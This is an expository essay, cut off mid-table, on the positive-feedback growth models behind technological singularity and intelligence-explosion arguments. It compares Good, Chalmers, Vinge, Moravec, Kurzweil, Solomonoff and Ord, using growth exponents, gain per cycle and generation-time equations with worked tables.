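# Positive feedback between intelligence and technology: the growth model behind singularity arguments

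## Positive feedback and the argument for a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical time when technological progress becomes so rapid, usually because machines have become more intelligent than people, that human affairs could not go on as before. Writers disagree about whether it is possible and when it might come, but most arguments for it share one idea. Intelligence produces technology, and some technology raises intelligence, either by helping people think or by doing the thinking itself, so the next round of invention starts from a better position than the last. This is positive feedback, which engineers and economists had studied before anyone used it to predict the future of machines.

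### Feedback that steadies and feedback that amplifies

Feedback occurs when a change in some quantity sets off effects that come back round and change the same quantity. In negative feedback the returning effects oppose the original change. When a room cools below the chosen temperature, a thermostat turns the heating on; the room warms, and the thermostat turns the heating off again. In positive feedback the returning effects push the same way as the original change. Put a microphone near the loudspeaker it feeds, and a cough comes out of the loudspeaker, enters the microphone again and goes round once more. ("Positive" is no compliment here. A bank run is positive feedback too.)

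A microphone near its own loudspeaker does not always howl. If the volume is low enough that each sound returns to the microphone at half its strength, a cough comes back at a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and soon nobody can hear it. At a higher volume, where each sound returns slightly stronger than before, even the faintest hiss grows into a howl. The howl builds faster when sound takes less time to go round, and it stops growing when the amplifier reaches its maximum power. The feedback is positive at every volume, but its strength, delay and limit determine whether it has a dramatic effect.

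The general study of such loops is cybernetics. In *Cybernetics and Second Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2003) trace the name to the Greek for steersman and the modern field to a 1948 book by the mathematician Norbert Wiener on control and communication in animals and machines. Early work in the field dealt mostly with loops that hold something steady. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) objected that this left out half the subject, and described "deviation-amplifying" processes, in which a small push grows into a large difference. For example, water collects in a crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, and the wider crack collects more water. Similarly, a farmer settles at an arbitrary spot on a uniform plain, others follow, and one of them opens a tool shop. A village forms around the shop and makes farming nearby more profitable, and the settlement eventually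 grows into a city, though no geographical feature explains its location.

Maruyama also gave a rule for telling the two kinds of loop apart. He drew a city as a diagram of quantities connected by arrows, marking an arrow with a plus if the two quantities move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. More people bring modernization, which draws migrants, who add to the population. This loop has no minus signs, so it amplifies change. More people also produce more garbage, which breeds bacteria and then disease, which reduces the population. This loop has one minus sign, so it counteracts change. In general, a loop amplifies change if it has an even number of minus signs and counteracts it if the number is odd.

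Counting signs shows the direction of the feedback but not its size. A city contains both positive and negative loops, and Maruyama writes that their overall effect "depends on the strength of each loop". A loop can also change from positive to negative as it runs. In his example, owners reinvest the profits from their capital, so capital grows until the tax on larger profits takes enough to hold it steady.

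### The singularity loop and its assumptions

The argument for a singularity needs a loop with two links, one from intelligence to technology and one from technology back to intelligence. More capable designers produce better technology, including better computers and programs, and better technology adds to the intelligence available for the next round of design. Both links are positive, so by Maruyama's rule the loop amplifies. The argument needs at least four assumptions to get from this amplification to a singularity.

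1. Both links hold. More intelligence really does yield better technology, and the better technology really does add to the intelligence that produces the next round.
2. The feedback is strong enough. Each turn of the loop returns a gain large enough to keep the process going, and to speed it up if the conclusion is to be an explosion.
3. The feedback acts fast enough. A strong loop that takes fifty years to go round would transform the world eventually, though nobody living through it would call it sudden.
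4. No limit comes early. Growth may well stop somewhere, but it has to stop far above the human level for the conclusion to be interesting.

The first assumption can appear to hold when it doesn't, as an example from Maruyama shows. An iron company and a tool company buy from each other. If each has plenty of other suppliers and customers, neither company's output depends on the other's, so there is no loop despite the two-way trade. If a nearby shipbuilding industry then expands and needs both iron and tools, the two companies will grow together, and an observer might mistake this for mutual causation when both are responding to the shipbuilders. Intelligence and technology could likewise rise together because investors were putting money into both, for example, so the fact that both are rising does not establish a loop.

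### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The word "singularity" entered the discussion before the feedback argument did. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology", which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Ulam reports this in a single sentence, in his own words, and doesn't explain why progress should accelerate or mention machine intelligence. In the sentence before it, von Neumann worries that people may come to value science less, a concern that points away from acceleration.

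The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines; there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence ...", and human intelligence would fall far behind. In a 1959 paper, which Muehlhauser (2012) quotes, Good had already written that once people put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, an explosion "will clearly occur".

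Good wrote "clearly" in 1959 and "unquestionably" in 1965 instead of giving an argument. The first half of Good's sentence is nearly true by definition, because a machine that surpasses everyone at designing machines can design better ones than people can. The second half, that an explosion would follow, needs more support. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term the 2026 paper applies even when people still do almost all the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. Repetition alone is therefore not enough for an explosion, which depends on how much better each machine is than the one before.

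The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument as a series of premises and identified the missing one, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He showed that the thesis might fail if, beyond some point, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence yielded only a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in this series would still design a better one, as Good said, but the gains would compound to only about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. If each machine were instead 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, the forty-ninth generation would pass 100 times the starting level, a multiple that Chalmers offers as an example of what superintelligence might require.

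Two terms from economics, elasticity and diminishing returns, describe the difference between these cases. Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. If a laboratory takes on 1 per cent more researchers and makes half a per cent more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. Diminishing returns means that each additional unit of an input adds less output than the last, as when researchers use up the easy ideas and have to work on harder ones. In Chalmers's failing series, a 10 per cent better designer builds a machine only 5 per cent better, so the elasticity for one whole turn of the loop is about 0.5, compared with 1 in the series that reaches 100 times the starting level.

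Diminishing returns in one link need not mean diminishing returns over the whole loop, because elasticities along a chain multiply. If 1 per cent more intelligence gives half a per cent better technology, and 1 per cent better technology gives 2 per cent more intelligence, then a 1 per cent gain in intelligence still produces another 1 per cent gain after a full turn of the loop. Diminishing returns also do not always stop growth. If the gains in Chalmers's example had fallen more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of the first 10 per cent, and so on, intelligence would have kept rising for ever, but it would have taken more than 600 generations to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

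Chalmers argues that his thesis needs to hold for only one type of system, and only for enough generations, perhaps a hundred, to reach superintelligence. He adds that the process could in principle begin with a system well below human intelligence, provided it could improve itself. These qualifications make the premise easier to satisfy, but it is still an empirical claim about how much a given gain in intelligence increases design ability, and Good's passage contains no evidence on that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who also studied the intelligence explosion, correctly framed the question as one about the "growth rates of cognitive reinvestment".

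### Faster turns and rising growth rates

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. He first used the term in print in a magazine column of January 1983, according to his own list of publications, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Ten years later, Vinge (1993) argued at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that once a greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much more rapid, and that it should include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". This adds to Good's argument the claim that each turn of the loop takes less time than the one before, as well as yielding a better designer.

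Vinge supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and people. The analogy makes the third assumption plausible for the thinking involved in design, but gives it little support where design requires building a factory and waiting for the results. Chalmers also points out that growth in speed and growth in intelligence are logically independent, so either could explode without the other.

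Vinge was the most explicit of the early writers about how the loop might break. He listed several routes from technology to greater intelligence, including computers, networks, brain-computer interfaces and biology, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But he also described a world in which it never comes. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of the day might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required. Technology would have failed to supply the extra intelligence needed to build its next generation, and the first assumption would be false.

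The level of a quantity is how much of it there is, and its growth rate is the percentage by which the level rises over a given period. If a machine scores 100 on a test and then 110, 120 and 130 in successive years, its level rises but its growth rate falls from 10 per cent to about 9 and then about 8. Steady growth of 10 per cent would give scores of 110, 121 and 133. This is exponential growth, in which the level keeps doubling in the same length of time. Scores of 110, 132 and 172 would mean growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is super-exponential. Vinge wrote of "an exponential runaway", but the process he described is super-exponential, because each turn brings the same percentage gain in less time than the last, which raises the growth rate.

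*The Socio-technological Singularity*, an entry in the online systems theory encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, states that scientific discovery doubles about every 15 years and that the doubling period is shrinking because people are getting better at communicating and processing new knowledge. The entry says Vinge expected the doubling period to reach zero, so that an infinite amount of knowledge would appear in a finite time. Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't make this calculation. He describes the singularity as the point at which existing models of the world stop working because something more intelligent than people has arrived.

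The entry also shows that a trend line proves little without a mechanism to explain it. One of its examples plots the delay between discovery and practical use for about a dozen discoveries. The line reaches zero in 2000, but discoveries still took time to reach practical use after that. Principia Cybernetica Web calls such models metaphors and warns against taking them literally. It is less cautious in asserting that intelligence, information and innovation do not face the limits that finite resources impose on other kinds of growth. This is the fourth assumption, and it needs a better defence than the remark that ideas are not material, because material brains and computers produce them.

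### Which meanings of "singularity" are about growth

By this point "singularity" had several meanings, and people who argued about it were often talking about different things. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and picked out those that concern the growth of technological or cognitive capability, since only these involve claims that can be examined with a growth model.

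| Meaning | What it asserts | A claim about growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Yes |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of further technology | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | An intelligence greater than human comes into existence | No |
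| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict | No |
| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | No |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings larger payoffs and more instability, and ends in a crisis | Yes |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | To some extent |
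| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in a finite time | Yes, the most extreme one |

The last entry in the right-hand column is infinite progress. Sandberg leaves it out of his growth group, but it is included here because it is plainly a claim about growth. He remarks that few people, if any, find it plausible.

Von Neumann's singularity, as Ulam reported it, is a form of accelerating change, and Good's is an intelligence explosion. Vinge combined the explosion with the emergence of superintelligence and the prediction horizon. These ideas fit together naturally, but they can also occur separately. Sandberg describes a case, taken from Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year, with no feedback and no acceleration. For a long time it is so far below the human level that observers notice little change. Then it crosses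 the fairly narrow range of human ability and keeps rising, which looks to them like a sudden leap. Showing that the feedback loop is weak would therefore refute Good's explosion but leave this route to superintelligence open.

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function becomes infinite, and some equations for accelerating growth reach such a point at a definite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this as a property of the equation, which will stop matching reality before then. Physicists likewise take an infinite value as a sign that a theory has left out something important. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. An intelligence explosion could stop at a thousand times the human level, without becoming infinite, and still be everything that Good predicted.

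## How the strength of feedback sets the growth curve

Two short equations describe the loop from intelligence to technology and back. Let I stand for the level of intelligence available for research and T for the level of technology, and let I' and T' stand for the amounts by which they rise in a year. (Nobody has an agreed unit for intelligence, but the equations need only some number that goes up as designers get better.) If each rises in proportion to the other, then

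I' = aT
T' = bI

The constants a and b are the strengths of the two links. If a is 0.2, for example, 100 units of technology add 20 units of intelligence a year.

Intelligence (I) and technology (T) both settle into exponential growth at the same rate, s. Something that grows at rate s gains s times its own size each year, so sI = aT and sT = bI. Multiplying these equations gives s²IT = abIT, so s = √(ab). With a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the rate is 10 per cent a year, compounding continuously, and both quantities double about every seven years. If one starts behind, as in a society with clever people and few tools, it grows faster until the ratio between the two settles at a fixed value.

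The growth rate is √(ab), so making one link four times as strong only doubles it. Cutting either link ends exponential growth. With b = 0, for example, technology stays constant and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Larger values of a and b make the exponential steeper, but no values make the percentage growth rate keep rising, which a singularity requires.

### Returns in the two links

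What can change the type of growth is the returns. Suppose that doubling technology does not simply double the yearly gain in intelligence, but multiplies it by some other factor:

I' = aT^p
T' = bI^q

Here p and q are the elasticities of the two yearly gains, so p = 0.5 means diminishing returns and p = 2 means increasing returns.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves a relation between the two levels, bI^q dI = aT^p dT. Adding up both sides shows that I^(q+1) rises in proportion to T^(p+1), apart from a constant that hardly matters once both are large. Technology therefore keeps pace with I^((q+1)/(p+1)), and putting this into the first equation gives

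I' proportional to I^m, where m = (pq + p)/(p + 1)

Growth is exponential when pq = 1, which is the only case where the exponent m equals 1. It is slower than exponential when pq is below 1, and when pq is above 1 both quantities reach infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians use the same pair of equations to study substances that react and spread. *Construction and stability of blowup solutions for a non-variational semilinear parabolic system* (2016) gives the solution for pq above 1, in which both quantities become infinite at the same moment.

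With diminishing returns in one link, say p = 0.5, the loop still grows exponentially if q = 2 and faster than exponentially if q = 3.

Economists derive the same threshold for AI research in a slightly different way. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) draw the research process as a diagram like Maruyama's, but give each arrow an elasticity instead of a plus or minus sign. They multiply the elasticities along each loop and add the products. In their baseline model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements to the algorithms. The existing stock of algorithms also directly affects how easy the next improvement is to find. For example, if past discoveries make new ones harder to find and this direct elasticity is −0.2, the product around the main loop must exceed 1.2 for growth to accelerate.

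The model of Cunningham and colleagues has the same threshold as the coupled equations but a different rate of growth beyond it. In their model, a better algorithm raises AI capability at once, so without the direct effect m is pq. In the coupled equations, both quantities have to accumulate, which brings m closer to 1. If p = 1 and q = 2, m is 2 when one link acts immediately and 1.5 for intelligence when neither does.

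### One equation and three kinds of curve

Most of the argument about singularities can use a single equation,

A' = kA^m

where A is the level of capability, k sets the pace and m is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is kA^(m−1). As A rises, this rate falls if m is below 1, stays the same if m is 1, and rises if m is above 1.

If A starts at 1, the solution for m = 1 is A = e^(kt), with t the number of years. For any other m it is

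A = [1 − (m − 1)kt]^(−1/(m−1))

When m is above 1, the bracket shrinks to zero after 1/((m − 1)k) years, and A becomes infinite. In the table, k = 0.1, so all three curves start by growing at 10 per cent a year.

| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | (1 + t/20)² | e^(t/10) | 1/(1 − t/20)² |
| Level after 2 years | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Level after 10 years | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
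| Level after 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Growth rate at year 19 | 5% a year | 10% a year | 200% a year |
| Level at year 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After two years nobody could tell these curves apart with any realistic measurement. After nineteen nobody could confuse them.

With m = 1.5, the first doubling of capability takes 5.9 years, the next 4.1 and the one after that 2.9. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is 20 years, and capability passes every finite level within that time. With m = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. With m = 0.5, the doublings take 8.3 years, then 11.7, then 16.6, so capability keeps doubling for ever, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

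Changing the constant k cannot move a process from one column of the table to another. If m is 1.5, doubling k makes capability become infinite in year 10 instead of year 20, but if m is 0.5, no value of k makes it infinite in a finite time. Over a human lifetime, however, k may matter more than m. With m = 0.5 and k = 1, capability multiplies by 36 in ten years, while the m = 1.5 curve in the table reaches only 4.

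An exponent m above 1 does not by itself show that a singularity will arrive this century. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents closer and closer to 1 and found that growth still reaches infinity, but later and later. With k = 0.1 and m = 1.01, it takes a thousand years.

### Gain per cycle

Engineers usually measure a loop's strength differently, by its gain per cycle, g. In a nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that split other atoms, g is the average number of further splittings each one directly causes. If one improvement triggers g further improvements, and each of those triggers g more, the total is 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1 and grows without limit if g is 1 or more. The cough that returned from the loudspeaker at half strength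 had a gain of 0.5, so the original and all its echoes together came to twice the original sound. A gain of 0.9 would multiply it by 10, and a gain of 0.99 by 100.

The gain g is easy to confuse with m because both have a threshold at 1, but crossing it means something different for each. The meaning of g also depends on whether an "improvement" is a fixed number of units or a percentage. The table assumes that every cycle takes the same time.

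| Value | As growth exponent m | As gain per cycle, in units | As gain per cycle, in percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Growth without limit, at a falling percentage rate | Levels off | Levels off |
| 1 | Exponential | The same amount added each cycle | Exponential |
| Above 1 | Infinite at a definite date | Exponential | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |

Chalmers's failing series, in which each percentage gain was half the last, has a gain per cycle of 0.5 and stops at a ceiling, whereas a process with m = 0.5 has no ceiling.

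Suppose an economist reports that feedback in AI research is "0.9, below the threshold". An engineer may take this to mean that a burst of progress will die out once the total gain reaches ten times the initial one. If the economist meant m, growth would never die out, and with k = 0.1 it would raise capability about a thousandfold in a century. Conversely, an engineer who says that each improvement now triggers 1.1 more may be describing ordinary exponential growth, but a listener who is thinking of m will take this as a prediction of infinite capability in a finite time. Both speakers can be right, and they could argue for a long time without realizing that they agree.

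Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology and defines it for AI research as the ratio of two elasticities. The numerator, recursive gain, is the percentage by which 1 per cent more capability raises research productivity. The denominator, hardening, is the percentage by which the same increase in capability lowers productivity because the remaining problems are harder. Small improvements amplify from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1, and fade if it is below 1.

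His model becomes A' = kA^m if we leave out the delay and hold both elasticities constant, with m equal to 1 plus the recursive gain minus the hardening. The reproduction number and m therefore pass 1 together, but the same reproduction number can go with different values of m. A recursive gain of 0.6 against hardening of 0.5 gives a reproduction number of 1.2 and an m of 1.1. A gain of 2.4 against hardening of 2 also gives a reproduction number of 1.2, but m is then 1.4, and the simple equation reaches infinity in a quarter of the time.

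Burtsev also warns that fast progress is not evidence that the reproduction number is above 1. Money, chips and hard-working researchers can raise the baseline pace (k in the simple equation) without changing the feedback. A process that has just crossed the threshold may also amplify so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

### Faster than exponential without an infinity

In the family A' = kA^m, every curve that grows faster than an exponential reaches infinity in finite time, but this isn't true of all growth laws. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord considers the general case A' = f(A), where the yearly gain can be any function of the level, and finds a general test for whether the curve reaches infinity in finite time.

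The test adds up climbing times. Where capability is rising at 50 units a year, the next unit takes a fiftieth of a year. In general a small step dA takes dA/f(A) years, so the time needed to climb from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

The curve becomes infinite at t* if this integral is finite; otherwise it never becomes infinite, however fast it climbs. The yearly gain must also stay above zero at every level, or the climb stops. For f(A) = kA^m, the integral is finite exactly when m is above 1, the same threshold as before.

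If A' = A log A, using natural logarithms and a starting level above 1, the proportional growth rate is log A. This rate rises without limit as A rises, so growth is faster than exponential. The time needed to reach a given level is the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log(log A) plus a constant. That also rises without limit, so A remains finite at every finite time. Because log A increases at a rate equal to itself, it grows exponentially, and A grows doubly exponentially. If A starts at 2 and A' = 0.1 × A log A, with time in years, the level is 6.6 after ten years, 168 after twenty, about 1.1 million after thirty and about 27 million billion after forty.

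Changing log A to (log A)² makes the integral finite, so growth again reaches infinity in finite time. Ord describes a series of functions between exponential growth and this outcome, each slightly faster than the last, but acknowledges that the range is narrow if f is treated as a power with a randomly chosen exponent. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) makes the same distinction between growth that diverges in finite time and growth that only outruns every exponential. For instance, growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months, continuing in the same pattern, outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

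It is hard to tell by measurement whether growth will lead to a singularity. If the yearly gain is A log A, its elasticity with respect to A is 1 + 1/log A, which is above 1 at every level, yet there is no singularity. If the yearly gain is A(log A)², there is a singularity, and the elasticity is 1 + 2/log A. At a level of one million, the two elasticities are 1.07 and 1.14. Ord concludes that a measured elasticity above 1 is some evidence for an eventual singularity but cannot establish it without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve. Cunningham and colleagues use their threshold only to judge whether growth is accelerating now, and they expect elasticities to change as research runs into bottlenecks.

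### Can anyone justify an exponent above 1?

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil disagreed about how strong the feedback is. Both of their models use the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W) and the power of those computers (V).

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computer speed (V), so that V = e^W. Independent advances seem to work like this. If one discovery halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip, together they give a fourfold gain. If a fixed number of people do the research, W rises steadily and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every couple of years. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, so W' = V. The yearly gain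 in speed is then V × V, which is the growth equation with m = 2, and V reaches infinity.

He thought it most realistic to add the contributions of human and machine researchers, W' = 1 + V. For a long time V is tiny and the curve is indistinguishable from Moore's law. Eventually the machines' contribution equals the human one, and V becomes infinite exactly one of the old doubling times later. If computing power had been doubling every two years, this would happen two years after parity.

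Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of it takes more computation. He then tried weaker assumptions. V = W gave only exponential growth, but V = W² again produced a singularity, which surprised him. He explained the square by supposing that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power grows as knowledge squared.

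Hal Finney, in the mailing-list thread *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected to the other link. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and so many computers and people would become harder to coordinate. How much this weakens the argument depends on which of Moravec's assumptions is used. Suppose knowledge grows only as the square root of computing power. With V = W², the square and the square root cancel, so growth is only exponential. With V = e^W, computing power grows at a rate proportional to its 1.5 power instead of its square, and still becomes infinite in finite time. Another contributor to the thread complained that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. The complaint was fair, because economists had been arguing over the size of these exponents, and the equations contain no evidence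 about it.

Kurzweil's equations, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), start from V = c₁W and W' = c₂V, where V is computing power and W is knowledge. Knowledge then grows exponentially at the rate c₁c₂. The rate has no square root, unlike that of the coupled equations for I and T, because computing power responds to knowledge immediately, whereas I and T both take time to build up. Kurzweil then adds N, the resources society devotes to computing, which grows exponentially, so that W' = c₂NV. Knowledge now grows doubly exponentially but never becomes infinite.

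This acceleration comes from outside the loop, since N grows on a fixed schedule whatever happens to knowledge. Sandberg questions that assumption. If extra knowledge brings in extra resources, N depends on W and the exponent on W rises above 1. Kurzweil's own description supports the criticism. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* describes "another positive feedback loop" in which people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, but his equation leaves out this link from W to N. Sandberg goes a little too far in saying that any positive feedback of this sort would bring back the singularity. If resources rose only with the logarithm of knowledge, the growth rate would be proportional to W log W, and knowledge would stay finite by Ord's test.

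In his other argument, made in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said an exponent greater than 1 was hard to justify on theoretical grounds. He preferred to multiply knowledge by its own logarithm, by analogy with the internet. Doubling the number of users doubles the number of people the network serves, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. Ord finds a similar form plausible for research, if each researcher gains slightly from the work of all the others.

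The analogy shows that a second factor can be weak, but not that it has to be logarithmic. The difference matters because replacing the logarithm with even the tenth root of W would eventually produce an infinity. Moravec's square also has a mechanism behind it, but he gave no data to show that the number of computers tracks knowledge so closely. Neither Kurzweil nor Moravec established an exponent. Kurzweil's other reasons were that past trends fit a double exponential and that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. The second reason is an objection to the curve reaching infinity, and it leaves open what the exponent might be before then.

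### Reading an infinity

In the worked example with m = 1.5, capability is 400 at year 19. It reaches 40,000 about five weeks before year 20 and 4 million about four days before, when it is doubling roughly every day. The equation must stop being realistic at some point before year 20, because a factory cannot deliver a new generation of chips every day, and if nothing else limited growth, the energy supply would.

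Something the model omits will limit growth before the predicted date, perhaps a delay in the loop or a ceiling of the kind that turns exponential growth into an S-curve. The date is still informative, because the timing of that limit depends only weakly on the level of capability at which it takes effect. A limit at 4 million instead of 40,000 allows a hundred times more capability but arrives only about a month later. The equation therefore predicts when it will fail much better than it predicts how high capability will be by then. As Ord points out, a curve of this kind may be right for only a short time and still be right over an enormous range of capability.

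A model of city growth that Sandberg describes uses an infinity in this way. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per head, which gives an exponent above 1 and a city of infinite size at a definite date. The model's developers expect the city to run short of resources and collapse before then unless an innovation changes the limits. Each such innovation restarts the equation from a higher level, with less time until the next infinity, so a growing city would need innovations at shorter and shorter intervals.

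### The exact coincidence

Some growth theorists reject every exponent except 1. As Sandberg reports their argument, in a plausible history knowledge should never reach infinity in finite time, and it should not begin from zero at a finite date in the past. An exponent above 1 breaks the first condition. In the worked example, the curve for m = 1.5 becomes infinite twenty years after the start. An exponent below 1 breaks the second condition, as with the curve for m = 0.5, which is at zero twenty years before the start. Sandberg replies that such an abstract model need not hold for all time, and if it isn't expected to, there is little reason to impose either condition.

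The usual objection is that exponential growth requires m to be exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason why the returns to research should give that value rather than 0.93 or 1.08. Economists call this a knife-edge condition. If the objection is right, a forecast of steady exponential progress needs more justification than a forecast of slowing or explosive growth, even though it usually sounds more moderate.

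The more growth a forecast covers, the more exact the coincidence has to be. Starting at 2 per cent a year, exponential growth multiplies the level by 7.4 over a century, and growth with an exponent of 1.1 multiplies it by 9.3. The two are hard to tell apart in rough data. Starting at 10 per cent a year, exponential growth multiplies the level by 22,000 over a century, while growth with an exponent of 1.1 reaches infinity. The objection is therefore strong only against claims about many doublings.

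Growth can also stay exponential without an exponent of exactly 1 if the number of researchers keeps rising. Ord traces this idea to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, in which technology makes a growing population possible and the growing population keeps technology advancing. Suppose the exponent is 0.5, the number of researchers rises by 5 per cent a year, and the yearly gain in technology is proportional to that number. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the number of researchers divided by the square root of A. This rate holds steady when the square root of A also grows at 5 per cent, which means that A grows at 10 per cent. Any exponent below 1 settles to a constant rate in the same way. A long record of exponential growth is therefore compatible with feedback well below the threshold, and growth would begin to slow as soon as the number of researchers stopped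 rising.

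## How long one turn of the loop takes

The growth equation A' = kA^m assumes that each improvement immediately starts to help with the next one. In practice, somebody has to design a better system, build or train it, test it and put it to work before it can contribute to further research. The time one turn of the loop takes is its generation time. A long generation time can slow growth a great deal, and if the generation time has any minimum above zero, capability cannot become infinite at a definite date.

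### Solomonoff's model

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modelled what would happen once machines could do computer science as well as people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out the simplest version, in which computers do all the research needed to make computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... add up to four years, and by then speed has passed every finite level.

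The researchers in this version work at their old speed until the next doubling is complete. If every small gain in speed helped them at once, the first doubling would take 1.4 years and speed would become infinite after 2.9 years. Waiting for the new machines therefore delays infinite speed by about thirteen months but doesn't prevent it, because the waits keep getting shorter.

Solomonoff's own version adds human researchers and money:

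C' = Rx
(log x)' = AC

C is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with the human community as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and R = 1 means a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. A is a constant here, not a level of capability, and equals (log 2)/4, or about 0.173. This value makes computing power per dollar double every four years if the human community works alone.

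The first equation has money buying more researchers as computing gets cheaper, and the second has more researchers making computing cheaper faster. Once the machines match the human community, for example, C is 2 and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives C'' = ACC', and adding this up from the start gives

C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

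Because of the square, C becomes infinite at a definite date for any positive R. Integrating the equation puts the date at 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. (Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, and Sandberg repeats those figures. They are slightly too high, though nothing in the argument depends on it.)

Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the time until growth becomes infinite less than five times as long. The computing power available for a given price doubles every four years regardless of spending, so a buyer with a tenth of the money can get the same machines by waiting about thirteen years.

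Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost 100 million dollars forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives R = 0.1. He did not believe growth would become infinite, since that would require an endless supply of new chip technologies, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years.

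Generation time casts doubt even on Solomonoff's hundredfold growth. In the equations, computing power per dollar is doubling every fifteen days by the time C reaches 100, and nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips that quickly. If a doubling instead always takes at least a year, however many researchers work on it, the community grows as before until C is 4, in the ninth year. After that, computing power doubles once a year. This minimum prevents C from ever becoming infinite, but it delays the hundredfold growth by less than three years, from 10.9 years to 13.7.

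### Why a fixed cycle rules out an infinity

Toby Ord proves a general result of this kind in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He replaces the smooth equation with one that moves in steps,

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

where A(n) is the level of capability after n turns of the loop and f gives the gain from the next turn. If every turn takes a year, the loop completes only ten turns in ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at the end, and no choice of f can change that. The same holds if the turns vary in length but never fall below some minimum, such as a day.

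For example, suppose each turn adds the square of the current level. In the continuous version, A' = A², a level that starts at 1 becomes infinite after exactly one year. Applied in discrete steps, the same rule gives the following.

| Turns completed | Level | Date if every turn takes a year | Date if each turn takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Start | Start |
| 1 | 2 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
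| 2 | 6 | Year 2 | Year 1.5 |
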